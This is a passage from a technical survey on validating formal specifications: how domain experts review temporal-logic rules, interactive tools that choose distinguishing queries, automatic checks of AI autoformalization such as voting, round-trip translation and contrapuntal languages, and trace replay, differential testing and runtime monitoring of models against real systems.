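During the development of *DafnyCert*, MutDafny had 40 ways of altering a program, but for some methods none of them produced a surviving mutant. Two members of the team read these methods' specifications and found behaviour that the specifications left unconstrained. Some, for example, fixed which items a list should contain but not their order, and none of the 40 alterations targeted order. The team added nine alterations to cover what they had found. Before that, the absence of surviving mutants could have meant either that a specification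 was good or that the tool had no suitable alteration.

Using real mistakes partly solves this problem. Dai and colleagues combine AI-written mutants with wrong answers that people had submitted to programming problems, and the Verus study similarly used test cases from contestants. Lahiri argues that altered outputs should resemble the errors that people and AI systems make. Collections of such errors exist for programming contests, but a company introducing a new refund agent will have few recorded mistakes to use.

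Adding more deliberately wrong answers does not help if no test reaches the faulty part of the specification. In Misu and colleagues' suites, five test cases per method were enough to run about 98% of the branches in the code. A wrong condition about a branch in the remaining 2% cannot affect any of the scores, and neither can a requirement missing from both the code and the tests.

The refund policy shows how a perfect score can coexist with such a gap. Suppose the developer has changed "less than $500" to "at most $500" and uses four tests:

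- John refunds $200: allow.
- John refunds $500: allow.
- John refunds $600: refuse.
- Mary refunds $200: refuse.

The policy accepts all four right answers and rejects all four wrong ones. But the shop wanted a limit per order, and each test contains a single call, so the tests cannot show that several refunds together exceed that limit, even when "allow" and "refuse" are swapped. To catch this fault, a test's input must include the earlier refunds on the order. A developer who has overlooked the per-order limit will not write that test, but someone who handles refunds every day might suggest it immediately.

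## Can domain experts tell whether a formal rule says what they mean?

Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because the intent exists only in the user's head. So a refund manager, a personnel officer or a lawyer has to review the specification in some form and approve it. Several experiments have measured how well people do this, and the results depend heavily on what they see.

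### Capture the flag

The simplest method is to show people the rule and ask whether it is right. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tried this in *STL* with 62 adults, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. The title stands for signal temporal logic, a language for rules about how quantities change over time. Each participant saw maps of a capture-the-flag game, each with a rule restricting how the blue team could move. To win, the blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants could answer that the rule was valid (every plan it allowed would win), that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a plan that would lose.

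On average they were right in 45% of their 30 cases. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

Most participants recognised valid rules, but when a rule allowed the blue team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Finding one doesn't show that a rule is valid, because a rule that allows even one losing plan is too permissive.

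Putting the rules into English did not make participants significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and they tended to prefer the English. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

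In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. The 55 participants had a simpler game and only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. One group only read the rules. The other two groups had to draw three winning paths that the rule allowed before answering "valid", or one losing path that it allowed before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked that each path obeyed the rule.

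The groups that drew paths spent about twice as long on the task as the readers, but their accuracy was 66% without the software and 67% with it, against 62% for the readers. These differences were not statistically significant. Without the software, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were meant to illustrate. Correct paths could also mislead people, because a faulty rule usually allows plenty of good behaviour, and finding some of it can look like evidence that the rule is right. When a rule was faulty, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who rejected it to have drawn paths that obeyed it.

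Neither study tested domain experts, and a refund manager knows far more about refunds than these participants knew about the game. But the participants knew exactly what counted as winning, and few real requirements are that simple. They struggled to work out what a rule allowed, and knowing the domain well doesn't remove that difficulty.

### "Exactly one refund"

People also misread individual formulas. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". They began the work after attending a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake introducing the logic and apparently nobody else in the audience noticed. In their survey of 29 researchers who had used the logic before, 15% of the translations from formulas into English were wrong, as were 28% of the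 translations from English into formulas. For a class of 57 students, the figures were 23% and 47%.

One mistake came up repeatedly in a later study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues' *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Fourteen people made it when they tried to write that a red light is on exactly once. Here is the same mistake in a rule that a shop's agent must issue exactly one refund:

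eventually (refund and next (always not refund))

This formula accepts runs with more than one refund, even though it sounds right when read aloud as "at some point there is a refund, and from the next step on there is never another." Suppose the agent issues refunds at steps 2 and 5 and no others. The formula is true if any step fits the description in brackets. Step 2 doesn't fit, because another refund follows it, but step 5 does. The formula would accept any number of refunds, provided that one of them is the last.

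People who write this formula seem to take "eventually" to mean "the first time". A correct version also rules out earlier refunds:

(not refund) until (refund and next (always not refund))

People also misread "until" in formulas. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, contrast two readings of "x until y", which differ on whether x must stop when y begins. Suppose a rule says that an order is on hold until the customer confirms it. Most people would expect the hold to end then, but the formula allows it to continue. The formula also requires the customer to confirm eventually, which the ordinary English sentence does not. In the 2022 study, about half of the class of 57 missed this requirement, as did 9 of 11 students in another round.

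Translating these formulas into English word for word is especially risky because the expert gives "eventually" and "until" their everyday meanings and approves a rule that the formula doesn't express.

The later study also compared three tasks. One group consisted mostly of people attending a research symposium on temporal logic, and another of students who had just read about it in a textbook.

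| Task | Symposium group, wrong answers | New students, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a given run satisfies a formula | 8% | 27% |
| Describe a formula in English | 20% | 48% |
| Write a formula from English | 34% | 66% |

Both groups did best when they had a specific run to judge, though the questions may not have been equally hard. A domain expert's task can be even easier, because a computer can check whether the formula accepts the run. The expert then only has to decide whether the run is acceptable, without reading the formula.

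### Choosing which case to ask about

An expert has time for only a few cases, so it matters which ones they see. *TiCoder*, a tool for programmers, chooses cases on which the possible interpretations of a request differ. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a program that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". A language model wrote several plausible programs. Some accepted "aa_bb_cc", and others accepted only two sequences, as in "aa_bb". The tool asks the programmer whether the program should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the answer is no, it discards the programs that accept it.

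It works as follows:

1. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each with an input and a proposed result.
2. The tool runs every test on every candidate.
3. It gives each test a score, which is the number of candidates in the smaller group (those that pass or those that fail) divided by the number in the larger group.
4. It shows the user the test with the highest score. The user answers that the result is right, that it is wrong, or that the program need not handle that input.
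5. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, then repeats the process with those that remain.

A test that every candidate passes scores 0, because a "yes" would eliminate nothing. A test that splits the candidates evenly scores 1 and eliminates half of them whether the answer is yes or no.

The same scoring would work for the parental-leave rule. Suppose a translator has produced four candidates:

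- A: full-time staff with at least 12 months
- B: full-time staff with more than 12 months
- C: the same as A, plus part-time staff with at least 36 months
- D: the same as B, plus part-time staff with at least 36 months

| Employee | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 24 months | eligible | eligible | eligible | eligible | 0 |
| Full-time, exactly 12 months | eligible | not eligible | eligible | not eligible | 1 |
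| Part-time, 40 months | not eligible | not eligible | eligible | eligible | 1 |

All four rules give the same answer for the full-time employee with 24 months, the obvious example to show a personnel officer, so the officer's approval would not help choose between them. Asking about the other two employees is enough to single out one rule.

Lahiri, one of the tool's designers, reports that in a study of fifteen professional developers, it raised their rate of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. The developers also found the work less mentally demanding. The study was small and used benchmark problems. In a larger test, the answers to the tool's questions came from the correct program instead of a person. After at most five questions, the language models' chance of producing a correct program on the first attempt rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. Real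 users would probably gain less, because they sometimes answer wrongly.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, apply a similar idea to temporal logic. Their program lists all the formulas up to a certain size that fit the user's answers so far, which can number in the millions. It then finds a run on which two of these formulas disagree and asks the user whether that run is acceptable.

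In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. One candidate formula requires only that a delivery come later. The program finds the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", which this candidate accepts and the intended rule forbids. The user rejects the run, which eliminates the candidate.

The method found the right formula for all 36 test rules when it compared every remaining candidate. After ten initial runs, it needed fewer than seven further answers on average. However, the answers came from a simulated user that always labelled runs correctly. One wrong label from a real user would permanently remove the right formula. The proof that the method finds the right formula also assumes that the program's search includes that formula.

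### Describing everything a policy allows

A tool can describe all the behaviour that a rule permits instead of choosing cases. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents *PolicySummarizer*, which does this for cloud access policies, which state who may reach which files. Such policies can be hard to read. In one example, a musician wants to publish the songs in one folder and the lyrics in another. The policy allows access to everything, then denies access to everything except those files.

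A language model could explain the policy to experts, but its explanation may be unreliable. Vatsa and colleagues found that reasoning models such as Grok 3 gave fluent, consistent explanations of policies but were right only 59% to 68% of the time when asked whether a policy would allow individual requests. Guessing would score 50%, since half of the requests should have been allowed.

The tool therefore first converts the policy into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the permitted requests, and extracts a pattern that describes exactly the files they can reach. For the musician's policy, this pattern has more than 4,000 characters. A language model then rewrites it as a short pattern that covers the two folders. To check the short pattern, the tool counts the file names up to a maximum length that match both patterns and divides by the number that match at least one. If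 this score is below a threshold that the user sets, the tool shows the long pattern instead.

The check is necessary because, across 546 AWS policies, the short pattern had little or no overlap with the exact one in 27 cases, though it scored a perfect 1 in 497. The summaries also cover only which files people can reach, not who those people are or what they can do with the files.

In a study with 41 graduate students and software engineers, the hardest task was comparing two policies that looked different but allowed the same things. Asked which files had become inaccessible, 39% of participants correctly said "none" when they read the raw policies, and 93% did when they used the tool. The share who could list everything that an overly broad policy exposed rose from 61% to 100% with the tool.

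Everyone did each task first with the raw policies and then again with the tool, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The team estimated that practice alone would have brought the number of correct answers on the hardest task to about 28 out of 41, compared with the 38 they observed. For that task, a solver could simply have proved the policies equivalent, as AWS's Cedar tool does.

The tasks had objectively right answers because they were about what the policies allowed, not what anyone wanted. The tool also makes it easier to consider whether a policy matches what people want, since a manager can notice an unwanted folder in a short pattern, but the study did not test whether managers notice such folders.

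### Restricted English and annotated law

Other methods involve the experts while the rule is still being written. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, has engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English with separate fields for the condition, the component, the timing and the response. For example, a shop could write "when confirmed, the refund agent shall within 2 minutes satisfy refund issued". FRET translates each sentence into temporal logic and explains its meaning in text and a diagram. Engineers can also use its simulator to change the values over time and see whether the requirement still holds.

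The fixed form removes some ambiguities. In this language, "when confirmed" means the moment the confirmation arrives, not every moment afterwards. But a reader who doesn't know this convention can still misunderstand the sentence. Siu and colleagues found no benefit from English wording alone. They did not test FRET, but their result suggests that the simulator may be more valuable to reviewers than the wording.

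Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented Catala, a programming language for statutes, in 2021. It relies on lawyers and programmers working in pairs, who go through a statute passage by passage and write the code for each passage next to its text. Statutes often give a general rule in one article and an exception in another. In most programming languages, the programmer would have to combine them into one chain of conditions that no longer resembles the law. Catala lets the exception remain a separate piece of code that overrides the general rule, so the lawyer can compare each article with its own code. The leave handbook could be treated the same way, with the part-time provision written beside the page that grants it.

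Merigoux and his colleagues found a bug in the official implementation of French family benefits while formalising the rules in Catala. Their work shows that a lawyer and a programmer reading the law closely together can catch errors in software already in use, but it doesn't show how often such a pair misreads the law. The two can share a misunderstanding, though the lawyer can at least ask what the code would do for a particular family, and the programmer can ask what the law is meant to do when two articles seem to conflict.

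### When experts disagree

Experts often don't have a settled answer, though all of these methods assume that they do. In the 2022 study by Greenman and colleagues, 18 of the students' wrong formulas were right under another reasonable reading of the English. In one prompt, the researchers used "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light would be on now or later, but some students took it to mean that the light would go from off to on. Even in mathematics, the three reviewers of the mistranslated matrix theorem disagreed widely about how faithful the translation was.

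Disagreements about what a rule means need a different remedy from disagreements about what the rule should be. Suppose two personnel officers consider a full-time employee who joined 14 months ago and spent four of those months on unpaid leave. One marks the employee eligible for parental leave and the other does not. They may disagree about whether "service" in the handbook includes unpaid leave. Past decisions or the handbook's author might settle the question, and the answer then belongs in the written definition of tenureMonths.

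Alternatively, both officers may agree that the handbook excludes this employee, but one may think the exclusion is unfair. Only someone with the authority to change the handbook can resolve that disagreement. If the person writing the formal rule adopts the more generous answer, the company's policy changes without anyone having decided to change it.

If the form has only the boxes "eligible" and "not eligible", the two officers' answers look the same in both situations. Reviewers therefore need two questions about each disputed case: is it eligible under the current policy, and should it be? The distinction matters more when a tool discards candidate translations after each answer, because an officer who answers the second question instead of the first may cause the tool to discard the correct translation of the existing policy.

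Experts may also approve a wrong result because it looks plausible. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which is right, so that they can't simply say yes. An organisation could measure this by mixing deliberately wrong results into the cases and counting how many its reviewers reject. If they approve most of these, their approval of the other cases is weak evidence.

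Even careful reviewers can judge only the cases they are shown. AWS's policy checker generates scenarios for people to review, and TiCoder generates tests, but both can leave out the case that matters. If every candidate for the shop's refund rule limits the amount of a single call, they will all treat three $400 refunds on one order the same way, so a method that picks cases where the candidates disagree will never show that one to reviewers.

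Open questions give experts a chance to raise such a case. Roy and Huang's program can also ask in plain language whether a formula leaves out something required. In the robot example, the reply that a delivery should follow a pickup cut the number of runs the user had to label from 20 to 16. But that requirement could be written with "pickup" and "deliver", the two terms the program already had. If a refund manager replied that the limit applies to the whole order, someone would first have to add a term for the order each refund belongs to.

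## Can a translation from text into logic be checked without a human?

A company that turns a long handbook into hundreds of formal rules can't show every rule to an expert, so developers want to check the translations automatically. A solver can compare two formulas exactly, but not a formula with an English sentence. Most automatic methods therefore produce a second version of the translation and accept the first if the two agree.

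Agreement between two translations is weaker evidence that they are correct if they tend to contain the same mistakes. Suppose each of two translators gets 20% of sentences wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4% of sentences, and even then they may be wrong in different ways. If they make the same mistakes on the same sentences, they will agree on a wrong formula 20% of the time, and comparing their translations won't reveal any of those mistakes.

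### Eight votes for the wrong specification

The easiest way to get another translation is to ask the same model again. In plurality voting, a model translates a text many times, a solver groups the logically equivalent results, and a translation from the largest group is chosen. Amazon's policy checker also compares several translations, with an adjustable threshold for how closely they must agree.

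Dai and colleagues give an example in which voting fails. In problem 135 of HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, a program must return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. An AI model, Qwen3.6-Flash, wrote 30 specifications for this problem, and 5 were right. Another 8 made the same mistake of accepting −1 for any list, even one that contains such a position. Those 8 formed the largest group, so voting selected a wrong specification.

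The chosen specification would miss a real bug. Suppose a program skips position 1, counting from 0. Given the list [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], it returns −1, and the specification accepts that answer, although the right answer is 1 because 0 is smaller than 6. Taking more samples would probably not help. The model seems to write specifications with this flaw more often than correct ones, and the more frequent answer is more certain to win in a larger sample.

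Engineers met this problem long before language models. In the 1970s, Algirdas Avižienis and his colleagues proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, and each version was run on a million inputs. Most were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because some parts of the problem were hard for many of the students. There is even less reason to expect independent errors from thirty samples of one model.

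### What survives a round trip

Another check is to translate the formula back into words. A model can then compare those words with the source text, or formalise them again so that a solver can compare the two formulas.

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, compare the wording of the source with that of the back-translation. Their tool, Monty, uses a model to check whether each clause in either text has a match in the other. In one example, if an item is inserted into a list at a valid index, the item at that index afterwards should be the inserted one. An index just past the last item is valid, because a program may add an item at the end, but one candidate formula left out this case. Its back-translation described the index as "less than the list size", the model detected the difference, and the candidate scored 0.525 out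 of 1, below the cut-off of 0.6.

Another candidate got a perfect score of 1 although it crashed whenever the inserted item was null, Java's marker for "no object". Java has several ways to test whether two things are equal, and the one this candidate used fails on null. The back-translation used the word "equals", which could mean any of them. A candidate that wouldn't compile because of a stray bracket also scored 1. Monty caught both faults only because it also compiles the candidates and runs them on generated inputs.

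*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) compares the original formula with one made from its back-translation. The test used 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 as translators. On the first attempt, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they differed, a model diagnosed which step had gone wrong and repaired it, which raised the range to 79% to 86%.

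This check can also miss an omission. Suppose a model formalises the parental-leave rule but leaves out the 12 months. The back-translation reads "full-time staff may take parental leave", and a model that formalises this sentence correctly gets the same wrong formula, so the solver finds the two formulas equivalent. Comparing the sentence with the handbook would expose the missing condition.

Comparing words fails in the opposite situation. If the model that writes the back-translation has learned that such rules usually require a period of service, it may put the missing condition back. The back-translation then matches the handbook, so the comparison misses the mistake. Comparing formulas would catch the mistake, because the second formula would contain the condition and the first would not.

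| What the back-translation does with a mistake | If a model compares the words with the source | If a solver compares the two formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | The words differ, so the mistake can be found | The formulas agree and the mistake passes |
| Repairs it | The words match and the mistake passes | The formulas differ, so the mistake can be found |

When machines translate between human languages and back, the return step can either correct an error or preserve it. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of operator manuals for farm machinery, cites earlier work in which a bad translation came back perfect because the return step had recovered the original meaning. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions can preserve errors. If that is also true of logic, comparing the original text with the returned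 text should become more reliable as models improve, while comparing formulas should become less reliable.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) gives some evidence of the danger in comparing formulas. It made one deliberate change to each of thousands of correct formulas and ran this kind of round trip with small, older models. The round trip passed 78% of the altered formulas on one set of simple sentences and 84% on another. On longer sentences it was useless for a different reason, passing only about 1% of the altered formulas and about 1% of the correct ones.

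Passing a round trip is still some evidence that a translation is faithful. In the Texas study, a separate language model judged that about 16% of the back-translations of passing rules contradicted the source or had no clear relation to it. With repair switched on, the rate was 1.4 to 2.5 times as high for rules that failed. These figures are rough because the judge was a small general-purpose model with known weaknesses. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a less favourable result, in which the round trip scored 0.65 on hand-labelled Lean statements and a competing check scored 0.85. The measure penalises both missed faults and false alarms.

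### Writing one rule in two languages

Dai and colleagues try to prevent repeated mistakes by changing the language in which the model writes. They call their pairs of languages "contrapuntal", after musical counterpoint, in which independent melodies fit together. The method works as follows:

1. A model writes ten translations of the text in ordinary logic. Many may be wrong, but wrong ones often contain useful parts.
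2. A program cuts each translation into pieces and makes every piece a building block of a new language. It does this twice, cutting in different places, to produce two languages.
3. A solver helps to choose the cuts so that both languages can express every one of the ten translations, but never with the same arrangement of blocks.
4. The model reads the original text again and writes ten translations in each new language.
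5. The program expands these into ordinary logic. It accepts a translation only if the solver proves it equivalent to one from the other language.

For the simplified rule "full-time ⇒ eligible", one language might have the blocks "full-time ⇒ ___" and "eligible", so the model has to fill one gap. The other might have "___ ⇒ ___", "full-time" and "eligible", so the model has to fill two.

Two languages with the same structure would not help. If the second language only renamed the two blocks of the first, the model could assemble them in the same order and make the same mistake. Agreement would then be no stronger evidence than agreement between two translations into one language. Adding even one block to the second language can cause this problem. If that language also had "___ ⇒ eligible", the model could again write the rule as one block inside another, and the pair of languages would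 no longer qualify.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on HumanEval+ and on harder problems from LiveCodeBench, using GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash with and without extended reasoning. They counted a specification as correct if it accepted every right answer tested and rejected every faulty program. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the three model settings.

| Method | Accepted specifications that were correct, HumanEval+ | The same, LiveCodeBench | Tasks with an accepted specification, HumanEval+ | The same, LiveCodeBench |
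|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round trip, comparing formulas | 49% | 28% | 65% | 52% |
| Voting | 52% | 43% | 73% | 49% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 60% | 57% | 30% | 9% |

The new method raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by an average of 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, relative to the best competing method in each setting. In absolute terms, the LiveCodeBench gain was about 14 percentage points. For Qwen with extended reasoning on HumanEval+, the round trip did slightly better than the new method.

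The new method accepts far fewer specifications, which is partly a strength. The models had written at least one correct specification for only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks. Voting accepted a specification for 73% and 49% of tasks, so it must have accepted wrong ones for many of them. A developer can send an unresolved task to a person, but has no reason to review a wrong specification once it has been accepted.

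Even so, about four in ten of the specifications that the new method accepted were wrong. The two new languages make shared mistakes less common but don't eliminate them. When two specifications for the same HumanEval+ task were both wrong, they were equivalent 25% of the time if the model wrote both in ordinary logic, and 22% of the time if it wrote them in the two new languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10% to 6%. Both languages come from the same ten translations, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, all ten were wrong.

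Disagreement between the languages can also reveal a gap in the source text. One HumanEval task asks whether a word, or any rotation of its letters, appears inside another word. The description doesn't cover an empty word. In one language, all ten translations required "yes" for an empty word, and in the other, eight of ten required "no". Either answer would be reasonable, so someone has to decide. A vote among the translations into ordinary logic would have hidden the gap, since 13 of the 22 usable translations required "yes" and only two "no".

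### Two agents read the same clinical trial

*When Verification Is Not Agreement* measured how often two AI agents agree when they formalise a text separately. The texts were eligibility criteria from 96 clinical trials, limited to numerical conditions such as a minimum age. One agent was told to read the criteria literally and supplied the conditions for a formal definition of an eligible patient in Dafny. The other was told to read for clinical intent and wrote a program that decides whether a patient is eligible. The second agent saw the names of the first agent's variables but not its thresholds. The Dafny verifier then tried to prove that the program always gives the same answer as the definition.

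In a preliminary version, both agents received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text. The verifier succeeded on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. This was weak evidence, because the agents had almost nothing left to interpret.

When each agent read the text separately, two copies of GPT-4.1 mini agreed on 59% of the documents the study could compare. Agreement was 79% where the first agent found one to three conditions, but 15% where it found eight or more. A newer pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, agreed on only 34%. In one trial, one agent read the text as requiring patients to be at least 18, and the other read it as requiring them to be under 18. In another, the agents differed only on whether someone aged exactly 18 could take part.

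These figures measure how often the agents disagreed, not how often they were wrong. The agents had different instructions, so some disagreement was to be expected. The study had no human answers for comparison, so nobody could tell which agent was wrong when two disagreed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed.

Some of the agreements meant very little. In one, the definition was impossible to satisfy, so no patient could ever be eligible. In another, body mass index was the only variable that both agents had extracted under the same name. They had used different names for a measure of sleep apnoea, so the comparison of their readings skipped it. In a third, the program got its answer by calling the first agent's definition. The design also limited the program to variables that the first agent had chosen, so the second agent could not add a condition on anything the first had overlooked.

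### A grammar in place of a second model

Clark and Katz avoid shared mistakes by comparing the AI's formula with the output of a different kind of system. The English Resource Grammar is a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. Their tool, FOL-Proof, uses it in four steps:

1. The grammar lists the possible ways to parse the sentence.
2. A second program works out which words can govern which others. "Every student saw a teacher" may mean that each student saw some teacher, or that there was one teacher whom all of them saw.
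3. Fixed rules turn each reading into a formula.
4. A solver compares the AI's formula with each of these. FOL-Proof accepts the formula if it is equivalent to any of them, rejects it if the search was complete and found no match, and otherwise gives no verdict.

Clark and Katz built a test of 2,000 long sentences with formulas. Half of the formulas were wrong, each because of a single change. FOL-Proof judged all of them correctly. The best AI judge, a small model, accepted half of the wrong formulas. On 3,000 translations that language models wrote for these sentences, FOL-Proof agreed with the reference answers 99.7% of the time.

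In all ten disagreements, FOL-Proof accepted a formula that the reference did not. Five came from sentences of the form "Some A is not P", where the AI's formula meant that no A is P. The grammar allows this reading if "not" governs the whole sentence, but hardly anyone would intend it. In the same way, FOL-Proof could accept a formula meaning "no refund needs approval" as a translation of "some refunds do not need approval".

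FOL-Proof also gives no verdict on many sentences, including 22% of those with correct formulas in one standard collection. When Clark and Katz let a reasoning program use only the formulas FOL-Proof had accepted, all its answers were right, but it could answer only 26% to 70% of the questions, depending on the collection. These collections use short, regular sentences, and the tool covers only a controlled part of English, so a personnel handbook would be much harder. The method also relies partly on AI, since a language model helped write the conversion rules for each collection.

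A grammar also doesn't capture what a policy is for. If FOL-Proof could handle the handbook sentence about parental leave, it would probably accept the one-way rule, since the sentence doesn't contain the word "only". The formula would match the wording but be too permissive for the company.

### Is perfect translation impossible?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no AI can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their proof uses an imaginary textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The textbook picks one of them, p, and defines n as the smallest natural number for which

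p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. It then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is trivial if n exists. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no such smallest number and r refers to nothing. Bastounis and colleagues hold that the remark then has no faithful translation and that a trustworthy translator must refuse to translate it. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n is an example, since x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always solve the equation. Lean accepts a translation anyway, because its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. So n becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the identity is true. The mistranslated matrix theorem depended on a similar convention in Lean's library.

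To know when to refuse, the translator must work out whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial when there are at least nine unknowns x. The proof builds on the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, which established that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution. Finding out whether n exists is harder still, and would be impossible even with a device that could tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no ordinary computer can do.

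They then add more alternations of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n. Each one makes the problem harder, and they can keep adding them without limit. In this sense they call faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

The theorem applies to a translator that must never be wrong and must always either give a faithful translation or report that none exists. It doesn't rule out reliable methods that may leave some cases unresolved, as FOL-Proof and the contrapuntal method do.

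The result also depends on what counts as faithful. A translator could write "assume that n exists" as an explicit hypothesis, much as Jackson would have an engineer write down an assumption about a lift, and would then not need to decide whether the assumption is true. Bastounis and colleagues would not call this translation faithful when n doesn't exist, but a reader who wants to see the assumption might prefer it.

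A worst-case result also doesn't determine how often translations fail in practice. No program can decide for every program whether it will stop, but tools routinely prove that particular programs do. A leave rule compares a few variables with fixed numbers and contains nothing like the definition of n. Mistranslations of it have more ordinary causes, such as a missing "only", and finding out how common those causes are requires measurement.

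Bastounis and colleagues also give examples from real translations, where the question is whether a Lean proof follows the written argument it came from. In 2026, OpenAI published a proof, both as a paper and in Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five. At another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ. The theorems checked in Lean still stand, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that Lean checked a different argument, so the check doesn't cover every step in the paper.

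Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a proof that got the roots' multiplicities wrong, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof with the right multiplicities, a smaller example similar to the silent corrections that Cornish and colleagues found. Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't by itself show whether the original argument was sound, because someone would have to check that translation too.

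Some practical evidence about automatic checking comes from Meta, which announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness. The project claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, who took part in the Lean community's discussion of the project, reported that he could not find one of these formalised statements without a fatal error.

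## How is a model of the world checked against the world?

Even a perfectly translated rule gives no protection if it depends on a false assumption about the world. When the winding gear of Jackson's lift wears, the car coasts 12 inches instead of the assumed 8. Neither a solver nor a second translator can detect this, because nothing is wrong with the text. Someone has to compare the assumption with real lifts. Engineers mainly make such comparisons by replaying recordings of the real system through the model, running the model and the system on the same inputs, or monitoring the assumptions while the system operates.

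### Replaying a recording

Trace replay tests whether a model allows what the real system did. A trace is a record of the system's states in order. The method works as follows:

1. Engineers add code that records the relevant variables before and after each action.
2. They write a mapping from the recorded variables to the model's variables.
3. For each recorded step, a model checker searches for an action in the model that leads from the first state to the second.
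4. If it finds none, an engineer investigates. The model may be wrong, the system may have a bug, or the mapping may pair the wrong variables.

SysMoBench scored AI-written models this way. Suppose a recording shows server B's vote changing from A to C. In the ZooKeeper model that kept both of a server's votes, B has voted for both A and C after the same step. The model checker can't reproduce the recorded state, so it reports the step.

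Replaying recordings against a model exposes behaviour that the model leaves out, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Replay is much worse at detecting a model that allows too much, because a model that allows everything can reproduce any recording. Engineers can partly compensate by altering some recordings, for example by changing a vote, and checking that the model rejects them.

A recording also covers only the conditions that occurred while it was made. If engineers test a lift for a month with an empty car, they don't learn how far it coasts when full.

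### Two versions of Cedar

Cedar, the policy language that AWS offers for agents' tool calls, exists in two versions. Applications use a fast program written in Rust. Cedar's developers also maintain a simpler model in Lean and prove properties of it, such as that a matching forbid always overrides a permit. These proofs cover only the Lean model, so the developers use differential testing to check that the Rust program behaves the same way:

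1. A generator produces random policies, some data about users and resources, and a request.
2. The Rust program and the Lean model each decide whether to allow the request.
3. A test program compares the two decisions.
4. If they differ, the developers work out which version is wrong and correct it.

Cedar's generators build policies and requests that fit together, because random text is almost never a valid policy and a random request rarely matches one. With random inputs, most tests would end in the same uninformative refusal.

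In 2024, Craig Disselkoen and his colleagues at AWS reported that writing the proofs had exposed 4 bugs in Cedar's policy validator. Differential testing and other randomised tests had exposed 21 more in various parts of Cedar.

Two versions can still agree because they share a mistake, as the students' anti-missile programs did. The method also requires a system that engineers can run as often as they like on inputs they choose, which is possible with an authorisation program but not with a motorist or a hospital patient.

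### Monitoring in operation

Monitoring continues after deployment, when the system meets conditions that nobody recorded or generated. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, use a tool called ModelPlex to build monitors for a model of two cars on a road. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, engineers prove that every state the model can reach from a permitted starting state is safe.
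2. A theorem prover converts the question "could the model get from this state to that one?" into an arithmetic formula with gaps for measurements.
3. During operation, the monitor fills the gaps with two successive sets of measurements.
4. If the formula is true, the model could have made the same move, so the proof covers the new state. If it is false, the proof no longer applies, and the system should switch to a fallback.

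The slow reasoning all happens in advance, so the monitor only has to do arithmetic while the car is moving.

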